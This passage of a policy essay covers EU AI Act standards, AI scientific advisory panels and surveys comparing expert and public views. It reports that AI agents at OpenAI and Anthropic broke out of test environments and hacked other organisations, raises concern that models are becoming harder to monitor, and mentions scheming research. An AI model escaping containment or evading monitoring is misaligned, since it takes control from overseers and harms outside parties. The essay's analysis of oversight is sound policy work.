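The postponement weakens the argument that standards are voluntary. If companies could realistically comply without them, missing standards would not have been a strong reason to delay the law. The Commission could instead have written its own "common specifications", which the Act allows when standards are late or deal inadequately with fundamental rights, but it told the Ombudsman that it had no plans to do so. Writing a full set would have required far more staff than reviewing one.

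Elected politicians at least voted for the delay, and voters can blame them for the harm to people whom biased software rejects in the meantime. Vera Lúcia Raposo, a legal scholar who thinks the Act demands too much, was dissatisfied for the opposite reason. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), she called the changes "more cosmetic than real" and argued that Brussels had only gained time.

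### Attempts to open up the process

European Ombudsman Teresa Anjinho spent more than a year on the complaint about JTC 21. In an April letter, she asked to discuss whether the European Commission has legal means to require more transparency from the standards bodies (Anjinho, 2026). On 25 November she found no maladministration by the Commission but still asked it to improve transparency (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

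In October, the Commission had proposed new rules for all European standards. One reason was uncertainty about the legal status of harmonised standards, according to *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012* (Adach, 2026). The proposal would set clearer deadlines, cut the average time a standard takes to four years, provide free access to standards that form part of EU law and strengthen the duty to include small firms, academics and civil society. In December, the *Joint position paper on the proposal for a New Standardisation Regulation* (2026), by SBS and two other business groups, welcomed the aims but called for stronger representation of small firms. Parliament and the national governments still have to agree on the text.

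### Which clauses suit a committee

Wider membership would improve the standards, but it would not give a committee the authority to decide every question in them. Specialists are much better suited to writing some clauses than others.

| Clause | Who should decide | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| What a system must record in its logs | Committee | Engineers know what investigators need to reconstruct a failure |
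| Which documents a company must keep | Committee | The main issues are usefulness and cost |
| How to measure error rates | Committee | Statisticians can check whether a method works |
| Which groups to compare | Political body, with expert advice | A group left out of the tests gets less protection |
| Which measure of fairness to use | Political body, with expert advice | The measures express different ideas of fairness |
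| How much bias or error is tolerable | Political body, with expert advice | Someone has to bear the remaining harm |

The quality management standard belongs mostly in the first half of the table, so it was sensible to give it to a committee. Risk management is harder because it includes deciding which risks are acceptable.

The division isn't perfect, because measurement methods involve inductive risk too. If a company tests the shortlisting program on 100 people from each group, the 45 per cent rate for group A has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. With 10,000 people from each group, the margin is about 1 point. A committee can calculate this and recommend a sample size. But when the limit falls within a result's margin of error, somebody has to decide whether the company or the applicants get the benefit of the doubt.

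If nobody sets a limit on an AI system's error rate, each company will set its own. But a single limit for every use would be a mistake, because an error rate that is tolerable in a spelling test may be intolerable in a police investigation. The committee could propose several limits for each use, and the Commission could choose one and publish it as a common specification, through a procedure that involves national governments.

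## Scientific panels on AI and their political counterparts

Politicians setting limits on AI need scientific advice from people who don't work for the companies concerned. Governments have set up three bodies to provide it: one for a group of interested countries, one for the United Nations and one for the EU.

### Three bodies compared

The oldest body writes the International AI Safety Report, which governments commissioned at a summit at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023. Yoshua Bengio chairs it, and more than 100 experts contributed to the second edition, published in February 2026. An advisory panel nominated by governments and international organisations comments on the drafts. Unlike governments at the IPCC, these advisers can't block a sentence, because the authors decide the final text. The report summarises research on what AI can do, what harm it may cause and how well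 safeguards work, but doesn't recommend policies.

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. Its 40 members review existing research, much as IPCC authors do. They published a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, less than four months after their first meeting.

The European Commission appointed the AI Act's scientific panel on 1 June 2026. Its 60 members help the AI Office enforce the rules for general-purpose models, rather than survey the evidence for a general audience. They advise on which models pose a systemic risk and how to test them, and they can warn officials about a specific danger.

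| | International AI Safety Report | UN panel | EU scientific panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints | The UK government chose the chair; governments and international bodies nominate advisers | The General Assembly, from the Secretary-General's list | The Commission, after an open call |
| Who drafts | Independent experts under the chair | The 40 members | Usually a rapporteur and up to two other members for each task |
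| Who approves | The authors | The members, by consensus; any role for governments is unclear | For formal alerts, a majority of the members |
| Does it recommend? | No | It is not supposed to prescribe policy | Yes, on how to apply the Act |
| How often it reports | Yearly, with shorter updates | Yearly, with shorter briefs | When the AI Office asks, or on its own initiative |

Some people serve on several of these bodies. Bengio also co-chairs the UN panel and, according to the member list in the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*, belongs to the EU one, as does Matthias Samwald. Each of them led one of the groups that wrote the Code of Practice. The overlap is understandable in such a small field, but it makes agreement between the bodies weaker evidence than agreement between separate groups of experts would be.

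### The fight over independence from governments

Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, describes the talks that created the UN panel in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. His bloc wanted governments to have more say in nominating experts and a loose link through which they could guide the panel's administration and governance. Richer countries strongly opposed any channel for government influence.

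Some governments wanted much more control than Oweke's bloc did. Tech Policy Press' *UN Launches AI Panel and Dialogue But Questions Linger* reports that Iran said the selection of experts "must remain firmly under the authority of Member States", and that others quietly shared this view.

The negotiators compromised on appointments. Under the draft resolution of June 2025 (United Nations, 2025), the Secretary-General holds an open call and recommends 40 people, giving "due consideration" to governments' nominations, and the General Assembly appoints them. Digital Watch's *Third revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* reports that the negotiators also barred UN employees from the panel, allowed at most two members per nationality and limited the resolution to non-military AI. Excluding military AI was a political choice about which dangers the scientists may study.

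Oweke thinks a panel needs both scientific credibility and political legitimacy. Too much government involvement damages its credibility, but governments may ignore a panel that has no connection to them. Developing countries had another reason to want that connection. Rich countries and large companies employ most of the leading AI researchers, so a panel chosen purely for research achievements might overlook the problems of poorer countries. But the 2014 meeting in Berlin, where delegates cut charts from an IPCC summary, is a good reason to keep governments from editing a panel's text.

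Governments could not agree on detailed principles, and Oweke says they adopted a vague resolution because it was politically expedient. At the IPCC, a plenary of all member governments sets the rules for handling conflicts of interest and approving reports. The UN resolution does not explain how the AI panel should get such rules. Tech Policy Press's *UN Scientific Panel on AI’s Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* says outsiders can't tell whether governments filter the panel's reports, or even whether the panel sets its own agenda.

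Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) had proposed a clearer compromise, in which an advisory council could change the wording of a report if two-thirds of its members approved each amendment. No single objector could block the text, but a two-thirds majority could still overrule the scientists on a question of fact.

The General Assembly approved the panel's 40 members by 117 votes to two, with the United States and Paraguay against, Newsday reported. An American diplomat called the panel "a significant overreach of the U.N.'s mandate". The panel has broad political support, but not from the country where most of the leading AI companies are based.

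### Independence from companies

Governments found it much easier to agree that the panel should be independent of large technology companies. Yet Oweke points out that four of the 40 members have their main jobs at large US technology firms. Critics have accused some of those firms of suppressing unfavourable research by their own staff, and Oweke doubts that the UN can shield the panel from the firms' influence.

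Four members with ties to AI companies cannot outvote the other 36, but they may not need a majority to influence a group that works by consensus. The case for including them is that companies have unpublished knowledge about their newest models. The EU instead bars employees of AI providers from its panel and lets panel members seek confidential information from companies through the AI Office.

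Companies could also gain influence through funding. Chatham House's *Can the UN’s new AI governance efforts weather the AI race?* (2025) reported that the UN office serving as the panel's secretariat would apparently depend on voluntary funding, including from technology firms. According to Oweke, governments had not wanted to give that office the job, preferring to draw on a wider group of UN agencies. They also wanted UN staff to provide only administrative support, because UN agencies compete for money and responsibilities and sometimes give self-serving advice.

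### Faster reports with less checking

An IPCC assessment takes six or seven years, while the UN panel has to report every year. Annual reports are sensible because AI changes so quickly. The biology trial with beginners, for example, was largely out of date when it appeared. But a shorter cycle leaves outside experts less time to find mistakes. The panel can also publish thematic briefs between annual reports. These get even less scientific scrutiny, so the most urgent subjects may be checked the least.

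The resolution asks for reports that are relevant to policy without prescribing it. The IPCC has the same rule, which is hard to follow in practice. The panel made a factual claim when it warned that countries relying on foreign models and data centres may lose practical control over AI's "standards, safeguards and local fit". But according to Tech Policy Press' *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration But UN’s Vision Entrenches It*, the panel also proposed a response, a Global AI Fund that the UN would help to organise. Whether rich countries should pay for poorer ones to develop AI is a value choice, so if this account is right, the panel has already gone beyond describing the evidence.

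The UN timed the report to inform the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva in July, within days of the report's launch. The dialogue is a forum for governments and other interested groups, and it cannot make binding rules. Governments did not have to approve the report, which protects its text from the kind of bargaining that took place in Berlin. They also did not have to act on it, so a government can ignore an unwelcome finding without explaining what is wrong with it.

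Governments can comment on the panel's work at briefings that its co-chairs give the General Assembly up to twice a year. The official who opened one briefing said it was also for the panel to hear governments' views, according to a United Nations transcript.

### Whether a definition can be neutral

In *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, Eryk Salvaggio (2026) objects to how the panel defined AI. The panel's report describes AI as machine systems that "broadly speaking, perceive, learn and act". Salvaggio compares this with three earlier definitions, two of them by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries.

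| Definition | Where the system's objectives come from | Does it mention that somebody designed the system? |
|---|---|---|
| OECD, 2019 | People define them | Yes |
| OECD, 2023 | Not stated; they may be "explicit or implicit" | No |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | Not stated; they may be "explicit or implicit" | Yes |
| UN panel, 2026 | No mention of objectives | No |

Salvaggio thinks the panel was trying to be neutral but took a political position by leaving out the people who build AI. Governments around the world will use the report, and he expects the omission to carry over into their policies. He partly blames Bengio's concern with AI systems that behave in ways their designers did not foresee, which he thinks draws attention to what a system can do and away from who built it that way.

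The panel's report gives a partial answer. It defends the broad wording on the grounds that modern systems have different architectures but all learn from data. Elsewhere it states that the main causes of harm are "design and deployment decisions", a sentence Salvaggio himself calls sensible. A technical reason for dropping "human-defined objectives" is that training can give a model tendencies its developers never chose.

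No such reason applies to the word "designed", which is true of every AI system, so this part of the criticism is stronger. But his prediction about policy is doubtful, because the AI Act's definition doesn't mention human-defined objectives either, and the Act still places most of its duties on the companies that develop AI. Lawmakers can assign responsibility in the rules, whatever the definition leaves out.

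### Four bodies in the EU

The EU has separated scientific advice from the representation of interests more clearly than the UN has.

| Body | Members | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific panel | 60 independent experts | Alerts and advice on general-purpose models |
| Advisory forum | Companies, civil society, academics, some EU agencies and standards bodies | Advice on the whole Act, including standards |
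| AI Board | The 27 national governments | Coordination between countries and advice to the Commission |
| Commission, through its AI Office | Commissioners and their officials | Decisions about requests for information, model evaluations, restrictions and fines |

Members of the forum don't have to be impartial. In November they elected two co-chairs, according to the European Commission's *The AI Act Advisory Forum holds its second meeting*. Catarina Santos Nunes, from the Portuguese analytics company Starkdata, represents commercial views, and Laura Lazaro Cabrera, who had criticised the Code of Practice for making human rights optional, represents non-commercial ones. Stating both kinds of interest openly is more honest than expecting a single expert to set them aside.

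Elected governments take part through the AI Board. The country holding the EU's rotating presidency has chaired it so far, but from the next meeting, expected in March, the Board will elect a chair to a two-year term (European Commission's *AI Board holds its tenth meeting* (2026)). The longer term should help the chair keep up with a technical subject.

### How independent the EU's panel is

The panel advises the European Commission, which also controls much of the panel's work. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025), the Commission appoints the members and assigns them to tasks in consultation with the chair. The AI Office and the Commission's research centre provide the secretariat, which must agree to the panel's rules of procedure.

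The panel's most independent power is to send the AI Office a "qualified alert". Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026) explains that the panel can do this when it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or belongs in the systemic-risk category. The Commission can then investigate the model or place it in that category.

An alert needs the support of a majority, 31 of the 60 members. A member working on a task needs the support of only a third, or 20 members, to ask the Commission to demand information from a company, but the AI Office can refuse. Suppose 25 members suspect that a new model could help someone make a biological weapon. They can ask the Commission to demand the company's test results, but they can't issue an alert unless they persuade six colleagues. Each expert has to decide how strong a suspicion should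 be before voting for an alert, which is a question of inductive risk.

Members can start work on an alert without being asked, which makes this their most independent power. However, the regulation provides for payment only when the AI Office has requested the task, so they do this work unpaid.

The conflict-of-interest rules bar panel members from working for an AI provider or having a contract with one that could affect their independence, but this ban doesn't explicitly cover contracts held by a member's employer. Marius Hobbhahn, one of the members, co-founded Apollo Research, which OpenAI has allowed to examine its models from inside the company. Members have to declare such interests publicly, and the Commission takes conflicts into account when it assigns tasks.

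The rules also do not exclude people from organisations that campaign on AI policy. Nicolas Moës, the vice-chair, has led The Future Society, which helped write the November letter calling for full enforcement of the Act. A company under investigation could reasonably object to such links, as campaigners do to links with industry.

Another panel member, the Oxford computer scientist Alessandro Abate, is also lead scientific adviser to the European Commission's AI Office, according to the Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. The panel's website still listed him as a member in November.

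### The panel's first case

In July 2025 the Commission planned to rely on the panel's alerts for a year, until its own full powers of investigation began in August 2026 (Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models’ enforcement gap*). But it did not appoint the panel until June 2026, so nobody could issue an alert for ten of those 12 months.

In the summer of 2026, AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of test environments and hacked other organisations. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reports that the Commission sent its first requests for information to more than 30 AI companies in August. OpenAI and Anthropic had already volunteered documents about the incidents, but the AI Office considered these documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to *‘AI must remain under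 human direction’* (Constantin, 2026).

On 9 October Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president responsible for technology, met the scientific panel to discuss the incidents, whether people can still monitor the newest models, and the possibility of AI systems improving themselves. The panel then contributed questions for the requests to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. Uuk noted that officials asked about the incidents and their effects, and about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

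This is a sensible use of specialists. Professional model testers know which records would show how an agent escaped, and a vague question would let a company give a vague answer. The experts helped find out what had happened, and officials kept the power to decide what to do about it.

The panel has apparently not issued a formal alert. The Commission mentioned none when it described the panel's work on 25 November, but the rules on what the panel must publish don't mention alerts, so one could have gone unpublished. An alert would have added little here, because the Commission already knew about the incidents and has been able to demand information on its own initiative since August. The power to issue alerts matters more when officials have overlooked a danger or would prefer not to pursue it.

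The main dispute is now legal. The AI Act exempts research, and both incidents happened during testing. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg the incidents might still count as failures to assess risk during internal research. Legal experts have questioned whether the Act covers this. Better evidence about how the agents escaped would not settle the question, so the Commission has to interpret the Act, and the courts may have to review its interpretation.

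Bloomberg's sources expected formal proceedings to begin in December or January, and these could end in fines. On 6 December the Commission's public position was that it was still assessing the replies. If it decides to evaluate the models, it can appoint panel members to do so. It would then have to consider whether those members could still advise impartially on related tasks, and remove them from any task where they could not.

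### Scientists and ethicists who recommend policy openly

Other advisers to the Commission have gone beyond describing evidence and recommended policy. On 16 November the EU's Group of Chief Scientific Advisors and its ethics advisory group published a joint statement, *The next phase of artificial intelligence* (Ethics Advice Mechanism). They told the EU not to weaken its existing laws and to enforce the AI Act effectively. They wrote that low-risk uses of AI can move ahead faster, but that highly autonomous systems and uses that would be hard to reverse need stronger tests, human oversight and effective safeguards. They also want Europe to be able to evaluate AI without relying on the companies that develop it or on other non-European organisations.

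Several of these recommendations depend on values. In July, for example, the EU had postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems, partly to reduce the burden on companies. Someone who accepts every scientific claim in the statement could still think that reducing the burden justified the delay. Similarly, deciding how much Europe should spend to become less dependent on foreign technology involves trade and security policy as well as science.

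The advisers did not present their recommendations as scientific findings, so the statement is not a science charade. Including ethicists also made it clearer that the statement was partly about values. Ethicists can show that an argument is inconsistent or leaves out somebody's interests, but they have no more authority than other citizens to decide how much safety is worth.

The advice is also general. The statement's abstract calls safety and security "absolute prerequisites" for developing AI but gives no level of risk that would satisfy them. Without a number like the one the EU's climate advisers gave, a government could adopt almost any testing rule for AI and still say it had followed the statement.

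## Whether AI safety experts and the public want the same things

If experts and the public cared about the same things to the same degree, it would matter less which of them made the value choices in a rule. Surveys can partly test whether they do, but most cover AI researchers in general, whereas the specialists who draft rules often come from AI safety, a much smaller field devoted to preventing AI systems from causing serious harm.

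### Who works in AI safety

*Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues, 2024) traces how three ideas brought several communities together: AI safety, existential risk (human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster) and effective altruism (a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources). The field develops and spreads its ideas through online forums, career advice, forecasts, research papers and prize competitions. Princeton CITP, a technology policy centre, noted when announcing a talk by Ahmed that members of this community now work throughout industry, universities and policy organisations, which ensures them a continuing voice in debates about AI.

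Much of the money for AI safety work has come from a few donors. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, Coefficient Giving, a funder linked to effective altruism, has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups preparing for highly advanced AI. Coefficient Giving is also Transformer's main funder. But *A genealogy of AI safety*, a LessWrong analysis, found that government funding overtook philanthropy around 2023, and that venture investors have put about $268 million into safety start-ups. Both can be true if governments spend more in total while donors still support many of the independent non-profits and training programmes.

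Many AI safety researchers in the San Francisco area also have friends, partners or former colleagues at the AI companies the field studies. Researchers inside those companies face commercial pressure to be optimistic. A former OpenAI researcher told Transformer that the company demanded much less support for claims about AI's benefits than for claims about its downsides. Donors who worry about catastrophe, meanwhile, favour research on catastrophe, and there is no reason to expect the two biases to cancel out.

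Transformer also quotes researchers who worry about studies of "scheming", in which a model secretly pursues its own aims. They compare these studies to attempts 50 years ago to teach apes language, in which researchers read too much into what the animals did. They think scheming deserves attention, but that a close-knit group of researchers who already expect it may see it too readily.

AI safety researchers who work outside academia have practical reasons for doing so. Until recently most academics dismissed AI safety as fringe, so people who took it seriously had to build their own institutions. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which is a long time in AI. When the AI professor David Krueger asked researchers outside universities why they avoided academic venues, some gave the less flattering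 reason that everyone they wanted to talk to was already working with them.

AI safety researchers' shared outlook affects what they choose to study more than whether their experiments are right, since a sceptic can repeat the experiments. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) finds that defining the field as any research that aims to reduce harm from AI conflicts with how safety researchers talk about their own work, which tends to centre on catastrophes from future systems. Somebody who studies biased hiring software is also trying to prevent harm, but many people in the field would not call that AI safety. It would surprise few people who know the field that the experts behind the EU's Code of Practice ranked loss of control above discrimination.

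### How far AI researchers disagree

AI researchers as a whole are less united. The 5 per cent estimate for extinction or a similar disaster comes from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), which surveyed 2,778 researchers in 2023. A larger survey, *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), seems to contradict that estimate. The survey asked 4,260 researchers in the summer of 2024, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Only 3 per cent named existential risk, and another 4 per cent named alignment and control. Malicious use came first with 11 per cent, followed by misuse, misinformation and jobs.

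In the summary *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam, the team member who sorted most of the answers, calls the result a corrective to media hype. However, the surveys measured different things. A researcher who sees a 5 per cent chance of extinction may still worry more about misinformation, which is already happening. The 3 per cent is therefore the share of researchers who put extinction first, and it does not measure how many think extinction is a serious possibility.

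The two teams also criticised each other's methods. O'Donovan and colleagues object that asking for probabilities treats researchers as forecasters and hides how uncertain they are. AI Impacts, which ran the 2023 survey, replies in its *FAQ* that every policy on AI already depends on guesses about the future, so it is better to hear the guesses of people who know the technology. It also points to its higher response rate, 15 per cent against 4. O'Donovan and colleagues report a rate of 7.6 per cent, but that counts everyone who started the questionnaire. They invited 99,516 people and used 4,260 responses, which is about 4 per cent.

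Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* also reports the complaint that effective altruism's preoccupation with speculative dangers draws attention away from discrimination, privacy and labour rights. If worried people were much keener to take part, they could have inflated the 2023 result. AI Impacts checked this by looking only at respondents who had given little or no thought to the effects of smarter-than-human machines, and their median was also 5 per cent. This is good evidence that people already worried about AI did not produce the figure. It is also a reason not to rely heavily on the figure, because people who had barely considered the question gave the same median answer as everyone else.

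In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and found two clusters of opinion. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe.) One group regards AI as a tool that people can control, and the other expects advanced AI to act as an agent with its own drives. Of all respondents, 77 per cent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43 per cent also thought people generally overstate those risks.

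Field suspected that some of the sceptics did not know the arguments. He asked about "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all find it useful to preserve themselves, and 63 per cent of those he asked had never heard of it or had only heard the name. People who knew the idea better were less likely to think the risks overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5 per cent of the variation in their answers. The correlation also does not show whether reading about AI safety makes people worry or worried people read more about it.

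In his survey, Field also randomly assigned respondents to read one of four short texts, including an excerpt by the computer scientist Stuart Russell on the dangers of advanced AI and a news article that did not mention extinction. Their opinions barely changed. A single passage is a weak test, and only 87 people reached this part of the survey, but a difference in basic outlook explains the result better than a lack of information does. Basic outlook may also shape the public's views. *What governs attitudes towards AI*, a study of 3,524 American adults and 425 technology workers, found that cultural values such as individualism help to explain people's views on AI.

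On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), safety researchers in Field's sample gave the claim that people overstate catastrophic risks an average of 1.6, compared with 3.3 for academics and 3.6 for people in industry. The gap is large, but its exact size is unreliable because the sample included only about ten safety researchers. A government that appoints safety researchers to draft its rules can expect a different view of the danger than it would get from AI engineers.

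### Where experts and the public agree

The best comparison of AI experts with the public is *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025), a Pew Research Center study. In 2024, Pew asked the same questions of 5,410 American adults and 1,013 AI experts drawn from the authors and speakers at 21 conferences.

| | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
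| AI will be good for the United States over the next 20 years | 56% | 17% |
| AI will benefit me personally | 76% | 24% |
| Very or extremely concerned about job losses | 25% | 56% |
| Very or extremely concerned about inaccurate information | 70% | 66% |
| Very or extremely concerned about biased decisions | 55% | 55% |
| Want more control over how AI is used in their lives | 57% | 55% |
| Worry more about too little regulation than too much | 56% | About 60% |
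| Little or no confidence that companies will develop AI responsibly | 55% | 59% |

The experts expect far more good from AI, but they are about as likely as the public to want control over it and to fear weak regulation. O'Donovan and colleagues found a similar pattern when they compared their researchers' answers with the public's in a British government survey. Both groups chose the same three leading harms (disinformation, use of data without consent, and cybercrime), but 36 per cent of the public doubted that AI could improve people's lives, compared with under 1 per cent of researchers.

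Experts also disagree with each other, so it matters which ones a government picks. In the Pew study, 63 per cent of the male experts thought AI would be good for the country, but only 36 per cent of the female experts did. Among experts at universities, 60 per cent distrusted the industry, compared with 39 per cent of those in companies.

More recent evidence is consistent with this. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (Loakman and Lin, 2026) surveyed 76 AI practitioners and 212 members of the public in 2025, and found that 46 per cent of the practitioners and 83 per cent of the public thought AI's present effect on society was negative. It recruited people through email lists, social media and a survey-swapping site, so the percentages are weak evidence about either group as a whole. Larger polls of the public alone show no sign that people have become more positive about AI. Pew Research Center's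 *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (2025) found that about half of Americans expect AI to make people worse at thinking creatively and forming relationships. A King's College London study, described in Computing's *UK public gripped by fear over AI's impact on jobs*, found that most people in Britain think AI will destroy more jobs than it creates.

Researchers and the public agree less about regulation when the questions become more specific. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) surveyed both groups on what governments should do about AI systems that might have feelings or experiences. Large majorities of both rejected the idea that governments should never regulate such systems, but 66 per cent of the public wanted regulation immediately, compared with 41 per cent of researchers. Sixty-six per cent of researchers opposed an outright ban, while the public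 was split. Drafters have to settle these specifics, including what regulation requires and when it starts.

None of these surveys measures how large a chance of disaster people would accept in return for AI's benefits. The closest question is whether the risks outweigh the benefits. In the comparison by O'Donovan and colleagues, 28 per cent of the British public thought so, compared with 9 per cent of researchers. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) cites another study in which American voters considered large-scale risks to society more likely and more serious than AI experts did.

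These answers mix values with predictions. Someone who expects AI to cure diseases can reasonably accept more risk than someone who expects it to take their job, even if both care equally about health, work and safety. To separate values from predictions, researchers would have to give everyone the same facts, for example by asking whether they would accept a 1 in 1,000 chance of a disaster that kills a million people in exchange for a 10 per cent rise in everyone's income. The surveys show that experts and the public disagree about what AI will do, but until somebody does this, it will be unclear how much their values differ.

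### What a change of wording can do

Small differences in a questionnaire can widen the gap between what experts and the public want, close it or reverse it. Loakman and Lin asked whether companies should be able to train AI on public data without the explicit consent of copyright holders. Only 4 per cent of the public were in favour, compared with 31 per cent of practitioners, so the public looks much stricter.

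O'Donovan and colleagues offered researchers several options, including a system that lets creators opt out. Among academic researchers, 47 per cent chose explicit permission, as did 43 per cent of those in industry and 37 per cent of the public in a separate British poll. Most of the gap between researchers and the public arises because a quarter of the public answered "don't know", compared with 5 per cent of the researchers. If we leave those people out, about half of each group wants explicit permission.

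Answers to questions about rare disasters depend even more on the wording. AI Impacts describes a 2023 experiment by Ezra Karger and colleagues in which one group of respondents saw examples of unlikely events, such as the 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then had to answer in the form "1 in X" instead of as a percentage. Their estimates of the chance of extinction were almost a million times lower than those of people who answered in the usual format. AI Impacts replies that nobody has repeated this result and that researchers who write "5 per cent" are unlikely to mean a tiny fraction of 1 per cent. That is plausible, but a shift of that size would take the risk from a thousand times the American nuclear safety goal to about a thousandth of it, so no regulator should base a limit on one wording.

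### Asking a panel of citizens

Opinion polls record what people happen to think when they are asked. A deliberative poll gives a random sample of citizens balanced information, lets them discuss it in small groups and question experts, and compares their opinions before and after. A citizens' assembly is similar, but usually smaller and longer, and its members write recommendations.

In October 2023, Meta and Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab held a deliberative poll on AI chatbots with about 1,500 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. Afterwards, majorities in all four countries thought chatbots should be allowed to behave like humans and use people's past conversations, as long as they informed users. The participants answered these questions without technical training. But Meta had chosen the subject, so the poll covered how a chatbot should behave,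 not whether a company should release a dangerous model.

Anthropic tried something closer to rule-writing in the same year. With the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, it asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot. The resulting set overlapped by about half with the one Anthropic's staff had written. The public's version put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities. Anthropic trained an experimental model on it that performed about as well as the standard one and showed less social bias. This is some of the most direct evidence that experts and the public would write different rules, though the exercise relied more on online voting than on discussion.

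A citizens' panel is most useful for questions that calculation cannot settle. Khlaaf and Myers West give an example from the nuclear engineer Chauncey Starr. One person disabled for a year loses as many days as 365 people disabled for a day each, but many people think the first case is worse. An expert who only adds up the days rejects that view, perhaps without noticing. Citizens could tell the drafters which view to use.

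### Advice that leaves the choice open

An easier method is to change the kind of advice experts give. In *The Honest Broker* (2007), the political scientist Roger Pielke distinguished an "issue advocate", who argues for one policy, from an "honest broker", who sets out the options and what each would achieve. An honest broker would tell policymakers which rule they need if they want a given level of safety.

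Statisticians can calculate how likely a trial of a given size is to miss a danger, and a minister can then decide how high a chance is acceptable and how much time and money to spend on lowering it. The biology trial with beginners, for example, would have needed about 500 people in each group for a 90 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of their success rate, roughly 380 for an 80 per cent chance, and about 190 for an even chance.

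Conditional advice works only if somebody has to choose between the options. The IPCC's carbon budgets are the best-known example of such advice, and their result is discouraging, because governments never chose which probability of staying within a temperature limit to aim for.

Britain let Parliament settle a moral disagreement among its advisers about research on human embryos. In 1984 a committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock recommended allowing such research for up to 14 days after fertilisation. Three members published a dissent against all research on embryos, and four others opposed creating embryos specially for it. Their statements showed that the members disagreed about the moral status of an embryo, not about embryology. The government later gave Parliament two versions of the clause, one that permitted the research and one that banned it. MPs voted without party instructions,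 and the 14-day limit became law in 1990. By contrast, the published reports of the Code of Practice's drafters did not give politicians alternative lists of compulsory risks to choose from.

Experts can also publish their default assumptions in advance, as the Red Book recommended. In 1998 the EPA set its health goal for chloroform in drinking water at zero, following its standing assumption that no dose of a carcinogen is safe. But the agency had already concluded that chloroform probably does have a safe dose. The chemical industry sued, and in 2000 a federal court struck down the goal because the law required the agency to use the best available science. The EPA later set the goal at 70 micrograms per litre. Because the default was public, the industry could see where the EPA had used it in place of the evidence. An AI regulator could adopt a similar default, such as assuming that a model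 has any dangerous ability it hasn't been properly tested for, and state what evidence would change that assumption.

### Cost, speed and who frames the question

Citizen panels cost far more than an online consultation, because the organisers have to recruit people at random, pay them and keep them together for days. They can also be slow. Meta published the results of its forum about six months after the discussions, and in that time companies can replace their leading models. The delay matters more when citizens are asked about a particular model than when they are asked how much risk to tolerate. People's values probably change more slowly than the technology, so a panel could set a general tolerance every few years and leave experts to apply it.

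Consulting outsiders can be quick. In November 2024, Raman and colleagues published a first draft of their risk thresholds that covered only dangerous capabilities that people might misuse. After they discussed it with people from universities, companies, civil society and government, the February 2025 version also covered harms such as discrimination and economic disruption. But the participants were mostly professionals, so the consultation widened the range of experts more than it brought in the public.

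Researchers at the Ada Lovelace and Alan Turing institutes in Britain think citizens know enough about AI to give useful answers. They told Communications of the ACM that the public understands what AI might mean for society and holds nuanced views that do not depend on technical detail. Citizens don't need to know how a model works to say whether they would rather risk a false alarm or a missed danger, but they do need a fair account of the evidence. Many AI experts would benefit from one too, since few of those in Field's survey knew the basic arguments about safety.

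Whoever writes the briefing for a citizens' panel and chooses the options can steer the result. A panel that hears only from safety researchers may come away more frightened than one that hears only from developers. Organisers can reduce this influence by letting opposing sides check the materials and letting participants call their own witnesses, but they cannot remove it, because somebody still has to decide which questions the panel considers. Experts who offer conditional advice have the same power, because they choose which options to present.

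### The case for keeping politicians at a distance

Some people would respond to the gap between experts and the public by giving elected politicians less control, on the model of central banks. A government that sets interest rates itself may be tempted to cut them before an election, which pleases voters at first and causes inflation later. Many countries have given the decision to central bank officials whom ministers cannot easily dismiss. In 1993 the economists Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers found that rich countries with more independent central banks had lower inflation, without visibly lower growth or employment. Independence may not have caused the lower inflation, since countries that strongly dislike inflation may also be the ones that choose independent banks.

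Kenneth Rogoff, another economist, went further in 1985, arguing that society can gain by appointing a central banker who dislikes inflation more than the public does, because this counteracts politicians' temptation to allow it. If he is right, experts' values don't always have to match the public's. Ministers may be similarly tempted to allow weak AI rules, because they can announce investment by AI companies this year, while a disaster caused by those rules may happen under a later minister. A regulator who is more cautious than the average voter might correct for this.

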